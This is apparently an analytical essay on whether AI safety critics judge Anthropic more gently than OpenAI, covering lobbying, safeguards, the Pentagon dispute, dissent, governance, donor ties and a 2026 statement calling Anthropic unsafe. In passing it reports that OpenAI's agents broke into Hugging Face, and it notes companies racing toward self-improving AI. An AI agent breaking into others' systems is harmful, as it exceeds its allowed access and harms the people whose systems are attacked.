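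The first four items are little help in deciding whether Anthropic deserves better treatment than OpenAI, which is in the same race. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index described both companies as "racing towards recursive self-improvement". The items are more useful for judging whether Anthropic is as different from its rivals as its founders promised.

Amodei is right that no company avoids every mistake. But the three he admitted all favored Anthropic: the letter made the break-ins sound milder, the comment justified racing, and the draft bill made it harder for officials to stop an AI company. Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the company that makes them. This is weak evidence, though. Even if mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt Anthropic, all three would help one time in eight, and Calvin was collecting complaints, so he had no reason to list mistakes that had hurt the company.

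### What did Anthropic give up?

Amodei answered with his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety at a large commercial cost, and said they far outweighed those on Calvin's list. The cost matters because a careless company that only wanted a good reputation would readily publish essays, but would be much less likely to turn away customers. A sacrifice is weaker evidence if the company had little choice or gained from it in other ways.

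#### Support for SB 53

Amodei listed Anthropic's role in SB 53 and other state laws first. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back the California law, and the AI Safety Index's reviewers noted that OpenAI had opposed it. Anthropic did not have to take a side, but complying with the law required little new work because it mainly requires frameworks and reports that Anthropic already published.

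The political damage was greater. David Sacks, then at the White House, repeatedly criticised the company in public. In October 2025 Amodei published a defence, saying that Congress was moving too slowly and that the California law wouldn't stifle start-ups, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He also answered a claim that Claude was uniquely politically biased, and Anthropic cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that had found its main model less biased than most competitors'. Sacks denied that he was targeting the company, so it's hard to say how much the episode hurt Anthropic. OpenAI took the other side and avoided such criticism.

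Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. People in the negotiations could confirm or deny this, but after the leak of the draft bill, outsiders shouldn't assume it's true.

#### Biological safeguards

Amodei's second example was Anthropic's strict safeguards against biological weapons. He wrote that the company had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models could help someone make such a weapon, and had blocked possible attempts at misuse. The AI Safety Index found that no company had run such trials with human participants on the flagship models it graded, so Amodei must have meant other models or later trials.

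Strict filters presumably turn away some legitimate biologists, which is a real drawback. But Anthropic's policy already required strong protections for models this capable, and an attack planned with Claude's help could ruin the company. OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards at a similar threshold. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's filtering "crazy aggressive", and if it is much stricter than OpenAI's, Anthropic deserves some extra credit. It deserves less credit for maintaining its filters, since it admitted in August that a gap in one filter had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

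#### The clash with the Defense Department

The best example on Amodei's list is Anthropic's refusal, in February 2026, of the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model. Anthropic cited concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. Agreeing would have been more profitable, and also easier, because the government was pressing it to agree.

The concern about surveillance was also practical. Platformer argued that the law would not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude as extensively as it could. The newsletter added that three labour unions had already sued two other government departments, accusing them of using AI to monitor people for their views.

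The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to keep certain limits, but those limits allow a great deal of military use. According to the AI Safety Index, reports linked Claude to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. The index's reviewers praised Anthropic's limits on surveillance but criticised its "questionable military engagements".

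#### The rest of the list

Some of the other sacrifices also served Anthropic's interests. Anthropic loses revenue by not selling to companies based in China. But Amodei also supports strict controls on AI chip exports, and these hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting the controls, so the two companies differ on this.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April, two months before the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend a later model, Claude Fable 5. No public order forced the earlier delay. But Mowshowitz thinks some of the considerations behind Anthropic's sacrifices weren't obvious to the public, so outsiders can't fully check how free the company was to choose.

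The most expensive item in Anthropic's record may be a recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, it was worth at least $15 billion at the valuation reported in March. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI was a much larger share, but it isn't a comparable gift because the nonprofit kept that stake in a company it had created.

Essays require less commitment from Anthropic than anything else in its record. In June, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, an idea that went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The proposal drew attacks, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that Sacks dismissed such a regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices, and warned of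 long queues of models awaiting approval. But the bill Anthropic later circulated privately would have made models hard to block, so the essay is weak evidence of what the company will lobby for.

### How do the companies treat dissent?

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

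Korbak said that the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged its staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers can break a confidentiality rule while doing their jobs, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly when a disclosure embarrasses it. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, whether they had permission, and how OpenAI had dealt with similar breaches by other employees. Without that information, the dismissals are moderate evidence against OpenAI. The company had invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack less than three months before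 the dismissals, and other employees may now hesitate to talk to an evaluator.

#### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September, a month before those dismissals, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives a count of 169 million views. That was 28 times as many as the 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's safety work, received.

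Coxon's posts are weaker evidence against Anthropic than some of the coverage implied. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described a former Anthropic researcher's alarm at what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab". But Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he must have spent most of that time at OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

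Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. This makes him more believable, though he gave up only shares he hadn't yet earned, whereas OpenAI had once threatened to take shares that people had already earned. He still has equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but he criticised OpenAI too.

Anthropic's response was mild. Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to paddo, other colleagues called the posts "broadly accurate". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building.

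Anthropic deserves some credit for agreeing with Coxon, but this was easier for it than it would have been for most companies. Its leaders have always said that AI could be catastrophic, and an employee who says the same supports their explanation of why Anthropic exists. Coxon's claim that the companies shouldn't be racing is a bigger threat to the business, and Amodei didn't concede it.

#### Are the two cases comparable?

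OpenAI fired people over how they had handled information, whereas Coxon had already quit and doesn't seem to have revealed any secrets. A closer match to the OpenAI firings would be an Anthropic employee who told an evaluator something the company wanted to keep private, but no such case seems to be public.

Senior OpenAI employees have also criticised the company openly, as Joshua Achiam did over its subpoenas. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. Open disagreement is therefore fairly common at both companies.

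The AI Safety Index offers broader evidence, which favours Anthropic. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. The reviewers thought OpenAI's record was inconsistent with its policy, citing the alleged firing of employee Ryan Beiermeister. They didn't name Anthropic among the companies with that problem, though they reached this view before the October dismissals. Still, Anthropic also used secret non-disparagement agreements until 2024.

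### Is Anthropic's governance better, or just untested?

Achiam has objected that people trust Anthropic's governance only because nobody has tested it. OpenAI's structure also looked sound before it was tested. Its nonprofit board had the power to fire the chief executive, and in November 2023 it fired Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

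The AI Safety Index's grades fit this objection. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is widest in governance, where part of the grade depends on whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's main safeguard of this kind is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. As far as outsiders know, the trust has never overruled management, so the reviewers could judge little more than the trust's design.

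Achiam works for Anthropic's main rival, but his argument is a good one. It justifies trusting Anthropic's governance less, though still more than OpenAI's, because an untested structure deserves more confidence than one that has failed. Someone who admired both structures before 2023 should have lost a lot of confidence in OpenAI's and some in Anthropic's. Employees who own shares and like their chief executive could probably defeat Anthropic's trustees the way OpenAI's employees defeated their board.

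Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has arguably faced one partial test. The company said in 2025 that its board could change the Responsible Scaling Policy only after consulting the trust. The trustees should therefore have had a chance to object when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Either they agreed, perhaps for good reasons, or they failed to stop the change, and both outcomes would disappoint anyone who was counting on them to protect the promise.

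The Pentagon dispute tested Amodei, who passed, but it didn't require the trustees to resist him. They may soon face a harder test, because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and new shareholders may object to further sacrifices like the ones on Amodei's list.

### How much gentler should critics be?

Anthropic's record justifies somewhat more trust on particular subjects. It is better than OpenAI's on state regulation and on refusing a powerful customer, and probably on tolerating employees who disagree. Anthropic also publishes more, so outsiders have a better chance of catching its mistakes. But outsiders shouldn't take its summaries at face value, because in August it left important things out of both its public Risk Report and its letter to Congress.

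On other subjects, critics have little reason to go easier on Anthropic. Both companies got a D+ for their preparations to control far more capable AI, and both are racing to build it. OpenAI is level with Anthropic or slightly ahead on risk assessment. Anthropic has the more detailed safety framework, but it gave up a more important promise.

The observer in the earlier example put the chance of carelessness at 60% for OpenAI and 30% for Anthropic. By a rough calculation, that gap is justified only if the evidence favours Anthropic by a factor of 3.5. Three independent pieces of evidence that each favoured it by a factor of 1.5 would almost be enough, since 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4. The Pentagon dispute, SB 53 and the treatment of dissent might be three such pieces.

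The observer must also count the evidence against Anthropic. If Anthropic's dropped promise and August omissions together count against it by a factor of 1.5, its overall advantage falls to about 2.25, and the chance that it is careless is then 40%.

These factors are guesses, and someone who gave more weight to the Pentagon dispute could reasonably reach 30%. But it would be hard to conclude from this record that OpenAI is reckless and Anthropic can be trusted.

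## Do money, jobs and friendships mute criticism of Anthropic?

Anthropic's record supports only some of the extra trust that people in the safety community give it, and their ties to the company might explain the rest. Many of them have friends there, hope to work there or depend on donors who own its shares.

A tie mutes criticism if the person who has it expects to lose something by speaking out, and therefore says less or says it more gently. Each part of this claim needs its own evidence. Having a dozen friends at Anthropic may not stop someone from criticising it freely, and people with no friends there may stay quiet because they have nothing to add.

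| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A critic has a tie to Anthropic | Investments, job histories, grants | Plenty |
| The critic expects criticism to be costly | A warning, a grant withdrawn after criticism, the critic's own account | A few accusations and impressions |
| The critic holds back | A softened draft, or private opinions harsher than public ones | One second-hand account without names |

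Friendship can also soften people's views of Anthropic without making them afraid to criticize it. Someone who has dinner with Anthropic's researchers every week may come to believe that the company is careful, and will then be as mild about it in private as in public. One longtime forum writer turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly out of fear that it would bias what they thought as well as what they said.

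### Ties to Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first funding round and are among the biggest donors to AI safety. Tallinn gave about $51 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, which ranks him second in the field to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). His stated policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so the groups he supports can expect more money if Anthropic's shares rise.

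Moskovitz's position is less clear. He used to be a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces a New York Times report that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman wouldn't name the nonprofit. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff and works closely with Coefficient. Outsiders can't tell whether money from the Anthropic stake will reach Good Ventures, but if it does, the safety groups that Coefficient supports could also gain from Anthropic's success.

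Anthropic's founders and employees may soon matter more than either investor. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which could have meant $37.8 billion in March 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the founders' commitment at $112 billion. Charities also hope for gifts from the company's 5,300 employees, and the company matches the shares they donate with shares of its own.

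Much of this money will probably go to causes such as malaria and animal welfare. But 1% of the founders' pledges would pay for nearly three years of all AI safety spending, which an informal estimate from around 2024 put at about $400 million a year.

People at Anthropic also know its likely funders and reviewers well. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy before he left to help design Claude's character. He showed his announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), to both employers' communications staff before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

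Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. Transformer reports that this was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has helped to create such ties. The 2025 forum post that criticised Anthropic's founders, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, complains that 80,000 Hours still recommends engineers to the company. One reader replied that the organisation seemed to list mainly jobs with some connection to safety. Even so, people who encouraged friends to work at Anthropic may find it awkward to conclude that their advice was bad.

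### The same people had ties to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister and lived in the same house as Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. So some of Open Philanthropy's closest ties to OpenAI were with people who later ran Anthropic. Moskovitz, whose fortune has paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more commercial.

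| Tie | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early money | Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in 2021 | Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in 2017 |
| Karnofsky's role | Employee, married to the president | Board member until 2021 |
| Future donations | Founders' pledges, staff gifts and a public benefit fund | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Jobs | 80,000 Hours recommends it | 80,000 Hours listed only security and direct safety roles in 2024 |

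OpenAI can still offer the community money. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) expects the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient to be the two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes. The foundation has hired one of Coefficient's staff, and the two fund work in some of the same areas. A safety group seeking grants therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI too. The community's ties to Anthropic can explain softer treatment of the company only if they are stronger than the ties to OpenAI, as they now seem to be.

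### Do critics expect to pay a price?

Anthropic knows that its employees' donations could be a problem. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might serve as reviewers.

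Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, says Coefficient hasn't funded her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient may instead doubt that PauseAI's campaigns work. The refusal also isn't evidence that Coefficient prefers Anthropic to OpenAI, because PauseAI opposes both companies' plans, and a grantmaker that wanted to protect the whole industry would have a reason to refuse it too.

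Oliver Habryka's organisation could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, which he blamed mostly on the grantmaker's fear of controversy and Moskovitz's politics. He thought criticising Anthropic was only slightly risky, mainly for people who told the company it was harming the world or should stop, and that mixing criticism with praise was mostly safe. He also thought Open Philanthropy had stopped worrying about criticism of OpenAI once its relationship with OpenAI broke down after the attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023.

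Habryka admitted that he was speculating. If he is right, critics who depend on Anthropic's friends for money will still complain about particular decisions but avoid severe demands. Critics responded in a similar way when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, with harsh words but mild demands. But they would also make mild demands if they sincerely believed that a weaker Anthropic would leave AI to worse companies.

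One grant suggests that a group can make technical criticisms of Anthropic without losing its funding. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that Coefficient helped to start, accused Anthropic in May 2025 of quietly weakening a security rule. Six months later Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million. Greenblatt had not asked for a specific remedy, though, so the grant doesn't show what would happen to a group that told Anthropic to shut down.

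Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stake in the two companies' rivalry. But Coefficient also advises wealthy donors, and uses its website to recruit people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Many of these donors could soon be Anthropic employees, so Coefficient has its own reason not to offend them. Coefficient also acknowledges in its conflict-of-interest policy that many of its staff have close ties to groups that benefit from its grants.

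### Hendrycks's claim about groups that wouldn't sign

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that other safety groups privately agreed but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. That would be the muted criticism people suspect, but Hendrycks named no group and described no threat.

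Hendrycks presumably knew what people told him when he sought their support. He also had a reason to believe that fear kept them from signing, because he could then assume they agreed with him. Some may have given him a polite excuse, since it's easier to tell a colleague that you can't risk your funding than that you think his statement is unfair. Hendrycks also has a tie of his own, since he has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

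People can agree with a statement and still not sign it for reasons unrelated to money. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* answers objections from people who supported a ban but had doubts about a statement calling for it. The statement about Anthropic singled out one company, and its supporters included people who want AI built as fast as possible. A safety group might share the statement's concerns but not want to appear beside those supporters.

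Leaders of two safety groups, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did sign *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In March, Transformer had said MIRI was unlikely to receive much money from sales of Anthropic's shares, so MIRI had little to lose by signing. This fits Hendrycks's account, but MIRI opposes the race to superintelligence at every company and would probably have signed even if it had expected more money.

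Silence of this kind is hard to document. A group that publicly admits it fears losing a funder may lose the funder for saying so. Funders don't have to threaten anyone, because applicants can guess what would annoy a funder. Groups that don't get a grant may never learn the real reason.

Hendrycks could strengthen his claim without exposing anyone by publishing how many groups he approached, how many agreed with the statement, and how many of those mentioned money. A journalist could then check his list in confidence and find out which groups took money from Anthropic's investors or staff.

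### Critics with ties who spoke out

Tallinn replied in a comment on the 2025 post about Anthropic's founders. He agreed it was fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. He argued that Anthropic would have raised the money without him, and that richer investors like him can give more to AI safety. He also said he appreciated the rest of the post and had upvoted it.

If other investors would have replaced Tallinn, his money made little difference to how fast Anthropic grew. His endorsement may have mattered more. He thought it plausible that having sympathetic investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, and an ordinary venture capital firm couldn't have given it the same endorsement.

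In December 2026 Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, told the BBC that he expected human extinction within a few years if people lost control of AI. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports that he called for a halt to training and praised the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. An investor who only wanted to protect his shares would be unlikely to praise that decision.

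Moskovitz said in November that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". Like Tallinn, he was criticising the whole industry, so we can't tell from his statement whether he judges Anthropic as severely as OpenAI. Both men are also billionaires who don't need anyone's grants, so they have far less to lose than a young researcher who hopes for a job at Anthropic.

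Some critics in less secure positions have also spoken out. In October, Shakeel Hashim attacked Anthropic's draft bill in Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy before joining the evaluator METR, has said that Anthropic crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Two Anthropic employees, Drake Thomas and Ethan Perez, publicly criticised the company's old assurances and its letter to Congress.

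Even the Center for AI Safety has a tie to Anthropic, since Longterm Wiki lists Tallinn as a member of the center's board. That evidently didn't stop the center from organising the statement. These examples rule out the strongest version of the charge, that nobody with a tie to Anthropic dares to criticise it, but we can't infer from them how many others kept quiet.

### What conflict-of-interest rules cover

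METR is in a difficult position because it examines the companies that give it access to their models. It says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. According to its donation page on the fundraising site Every.org, METR can't accept gifts from employees of leading AI companies.

METR has also described looser rules. In an undated forum post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, if those gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it was usually stricter. The ban on all employee gifts is the safest of these rules, because a gift of shares from an Anthropic employee could bring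 a matching gift from the company.

METR still gets free use of models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. Free access could make METR more polite to both companies, but it wouldn't by itself make METR prefer Anthropic. METR's rules didn't prevent it from publicly questioning Anthropic's August Risk Report.

Other groups have fewer safeguards. Transformer found that Epoch AI, which tracks AI's abilities, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, MIRI and the research group FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from employees of leading AI companies.

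Disclosure rules also tend to leave out friendship. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't directly cover that company, but the publication won't disclose a friendship. Listing every friend might be impractical in such a small field, but without disclosure, readers can't tell whether a mild article reflects the evidence or a friendship.

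### Comparing critics with and without ties

The best test would measure whether people with ties to Anthropic judge it more gently, relative to OpenAI, than people without those ties do. Comparing only the two groups' views of Anthropic isn't enough, because people with ties to one AI company may be gentler with all of them.

Suppose people in both groups rate how badly each company has behaved, from 0 to 10. These numbers are invented:

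| Group | OpenAI | Anthropic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with ties to Anthropic | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| People without ties | 8 | 7 | 1 |

People with ties rate Anthropic's conduct four points less harshly than people without them. But they are also two points easier on OpenAI, so only the other two points are special treatment for Anthropic:

(6 − 3) − (8 − 7) = 2.

The ties might still not have caused those two points, because people who already admire Anthropic are more likely to invest in it, apply for jobs there and make friends with its staff. To test this, a researcher would need to survey the same people before and after they gained or lost a tie, and compare them with similar people whose ties hadn't changed.

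Nobody seems to have published such a study, but a few public reactions allow a crude comparison. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, METR's Chris Painter was restrained, while Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky were scathing. METR's investigators were also polite about OpenAI, and accepted its restrictive terms for the Hugging Face investigation as part of an excellent precedent, so Painter's restraint need not reflect METR's dependence on Anthropic. Tegmark had responded to OpenAI's changes in 2025 by condemning the whole industry's race to the bottom. METR seems measured and Tegmark harsh about both companies, so these cases show no special leniency towards Anthropic.

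They are also too few to settle the matter, and the groups aren't cleanly separated, because Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads. Ties to Anthropic's investors are so common in the safety community that researchers might have to look outside it to find people without them.

Employees' criticism of rival companies is more suggestive. OpenAI's Noam Brown attacked Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, and Todor Markov, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, accused Altman of lying. Both critics may have been right, but a person's employer can affect which company's faults they discuss.

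The Future of Life Institute already has roughly the right kind of data in the confidential grades that reviewers gave for its AI Safety Index. It could publish them without names and say which reviewers had financial, career or close personal ties to either company. Seven reviewers are too few for a firm answer, but the institute could collect the same information from future reviewers.

Researchers will soon be able to run a better test. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Researchers could record what safety groups say about both companies before then, and again after the donations arrive. If the groups that received money became gentler with Anthropic but not with OpenAI, and similar groups that received none didn't change, the donations would be a likely cause. Groups might already be softening their criticism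 in the hope of a donation, so researchers should also look at what they said before Anthropic's shares became so valuable.

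## Is Anthropic now held to a stricter standard than OpenAI?

Many people have criticised Anthropic by name, despite any pressure to keep quiet. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a large group of academics, campaigners and technologists published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". They mentioned its rivals only in passing and named none of them. If critics now attack Anthropic for things they let pass at OpenAI, this statement is the obvious place to look for evidence.

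### The MisAnthropic Statement

The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuse Anthropic of three things:

- racing to build AI that improves itself, while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control
- using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public
- quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation"

The accusation of racing is well supported. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to Constantin, the center also objects that the company presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. But Nolan (2026) notes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus.

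The word "quietly" does not fairly describe Anthropic's biggest retreat, because the company openly announced that it was dropping its promise to pause. The word better fits Anthropic's narrowing of a security rule eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The leaked draft bill supports the accusation about lobbying, but the signatories leave out Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws.

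Much of this applies to OpenAI too. It is in the same race, loosened its safety framework in 2025, and opposed SB 1047 outright. The organisers write that Anthropic and its rivals are all racing to build superintelligence, but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) likewise presents the statement as challenging the gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct.

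If the objection to Anthropic is that it profits from a moral reputation, a similar objection applies to OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't call itself a safety company, but it started with a promise to work for all of humanity, and donors pledged it a large sum.

#### Who signed

The site lists about 90 people. Roughly 20 lead or work for groups such as the Future of Life Institute, MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI, which focus on severe risks from AI. University researchers in the field, such as Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, also signed. Many of the others are eminent in subjects far from AI safety. They include the Fields medallists Peter Scholze and James Maynard, the economist Oliver Hart, several moral philosophers and two novelists.

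Some signatories want the opposite of what the safety groups want. They include several advocates of open-source AI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement whose members want AI built as fast as possible. They could sign the same text as PauseAI partly because "self-serving regulation" can be read in two ways. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. An accelerationist can take the phrase to mean that Anthropic wants strict rules to burden smaller competitors, which is David Sacks's complaint. Anthropic couldn't satisfy both groups by changing its lobbying, so the breadth of the coalition is weaker evidence against the company than it looks.

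Others have competing businesses. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into four months earlier, so he presumably wasn't ranking the two companies by how much their agents had harmed it.

Three of the safety advocates on the list had been attacking OpenAI for a long time before they signed a statement against Anthropic, so they evidently don't excuse OpenAI. Gary Marcus and Max Tegmark both criticised OpenAI's revised framework within a day of its release in 2025, and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project accused the company of breaking California law in February 2026.

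Several people who had studied both companies closely aren't on the list, including Zvi Mowshowitz, Oliver Habryka, Ryan Greenblatt and Nathan Calvin. All four had criticised Anthropic, sometimes harshly. They may have disliked the wording or the other signatories, or the organisers may not have asked them. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, says some safety groups stayed away because they feared losing money or relationships.

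Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the statement directly. Ten days later, a spokesperson gave Nolan a general defence, saying that the company had tried to start a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Nobody prominent seems to have publicly objected that the statement spared OpenAI.

### Campaigns against OpenAI

The closest equivalents came in 2025, when OpenAI was changing its legal form. In April, a group that included former employees, law professors and Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware in an open letter to stop the change because it would take control away from OpenAI's nonprofit. In June, The Midas Project and another watchdog published The OpenAI Files, a collection of evidence about how the company was run. A second open letter, in August, pressed OpenAI to answer questions about the change.

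| | April letter about OpenAI | The OpenAI Files | Statement about Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | June 2025 | November 2026 |
| Occasion | Plan to change OpenAI's legal form | The same plan | Sale of shares to the public |
| Main complaint | OpenAI was abandoning its charitable purpose | Poor governance, leadership and safety culture | Anthropic doesn't live up to its safety claims |
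| Demand | That officials block the plan | More responsible governance and leadership | That people reject Anthropic's attempt to amass power |

The April letter asked for much more than the statement about Anthropic did. It asked two officials with legal power over OpenAI to stop a transaction worth billions of dollars. The following month, OpenAI said that its nonprofit would stay in control. The statement about Anthropic is harsher and judges the whole company, but it doesn't ask investors, officials or Anthropic itself to do anything specific.

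OpenAI's critics also campaigned for it to keep a promise, since it had raised money and recruited staff as a nonprofit that would serve humanity. They used the organisers' main argument against OpenAI more than a year before anyone used it against Anthropic in this way. Some of the same people took part both times. Oliver Hart signed both the April letter and the statement about Anthropic, and Johnston's group helped produce The OpenAI Files.

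Timing explains some of the remaining difference. Critics organised against each company when its ownership was about to change, because officials and investors were paying attention then. OpenAI was also heading towards a stock market listing in 2026. If it sells shares to the public and the same safety groups say nothing, that will be decent evidence that they hold Anthropic to a stricter standard.

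### Should a company that promises more get more blame?

The organisers' reason for singling out Anthropic depends on an argument that its critics often make:

1. Anthropic claims to be more careful than its rivals.
2. People give it money, work and political influence partly because they believe the claim.
3. A company that gains from a claim ought to live up to it.
4. Anthropic hasn't lived up to it.
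5. Critics may therefore blame Anthropic more than a rival that does the same things but never made the claim.

Anthropic plainly makes the claim, and there is good evidence that the company benefits from it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic in October 2024 largely out of a belief that its staff were altruistic and that Dario Amodei cared deeply about the world. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. OpenAI would have found it much harder to hire them by then.

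It's also reasonable to expect a company to live up to claims it profits from. Anthropic has kept some promises and dropped others, so it's harder to say whether it has done so.

Suppose a third company builds the same model as Anthropic, with the same safeguards, but has never made any promises. Nobody can call this company a hypocrite, and it hasn't misled its employees, so people have one less complaint against it. But its model is just as likely to cause a catastrophe, so people should fear both models equally and a regulator should treat them the same way.

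So the argument justifies blaming Anthropic more for hypocrisy, but not for the danger it creates. An engineer who turned down other jobs because of Anthropic's promises has a special grievance against it. But someone who only wants to avoid dying in an AI catastrophe has no reason to care whether the company that caused it had a good mission statement.

One objection is that breaking a promise can do harm that a company that made no promise can't do, because people may rely on the promise. Lawmakers might put off regulating AI because they trust a company to restrain itself. Talented researchers might help a company build more powerful models because they expect it to pause before those models become too risky. Habryka made this kind of complaint about the Responsible Scaling Policy.

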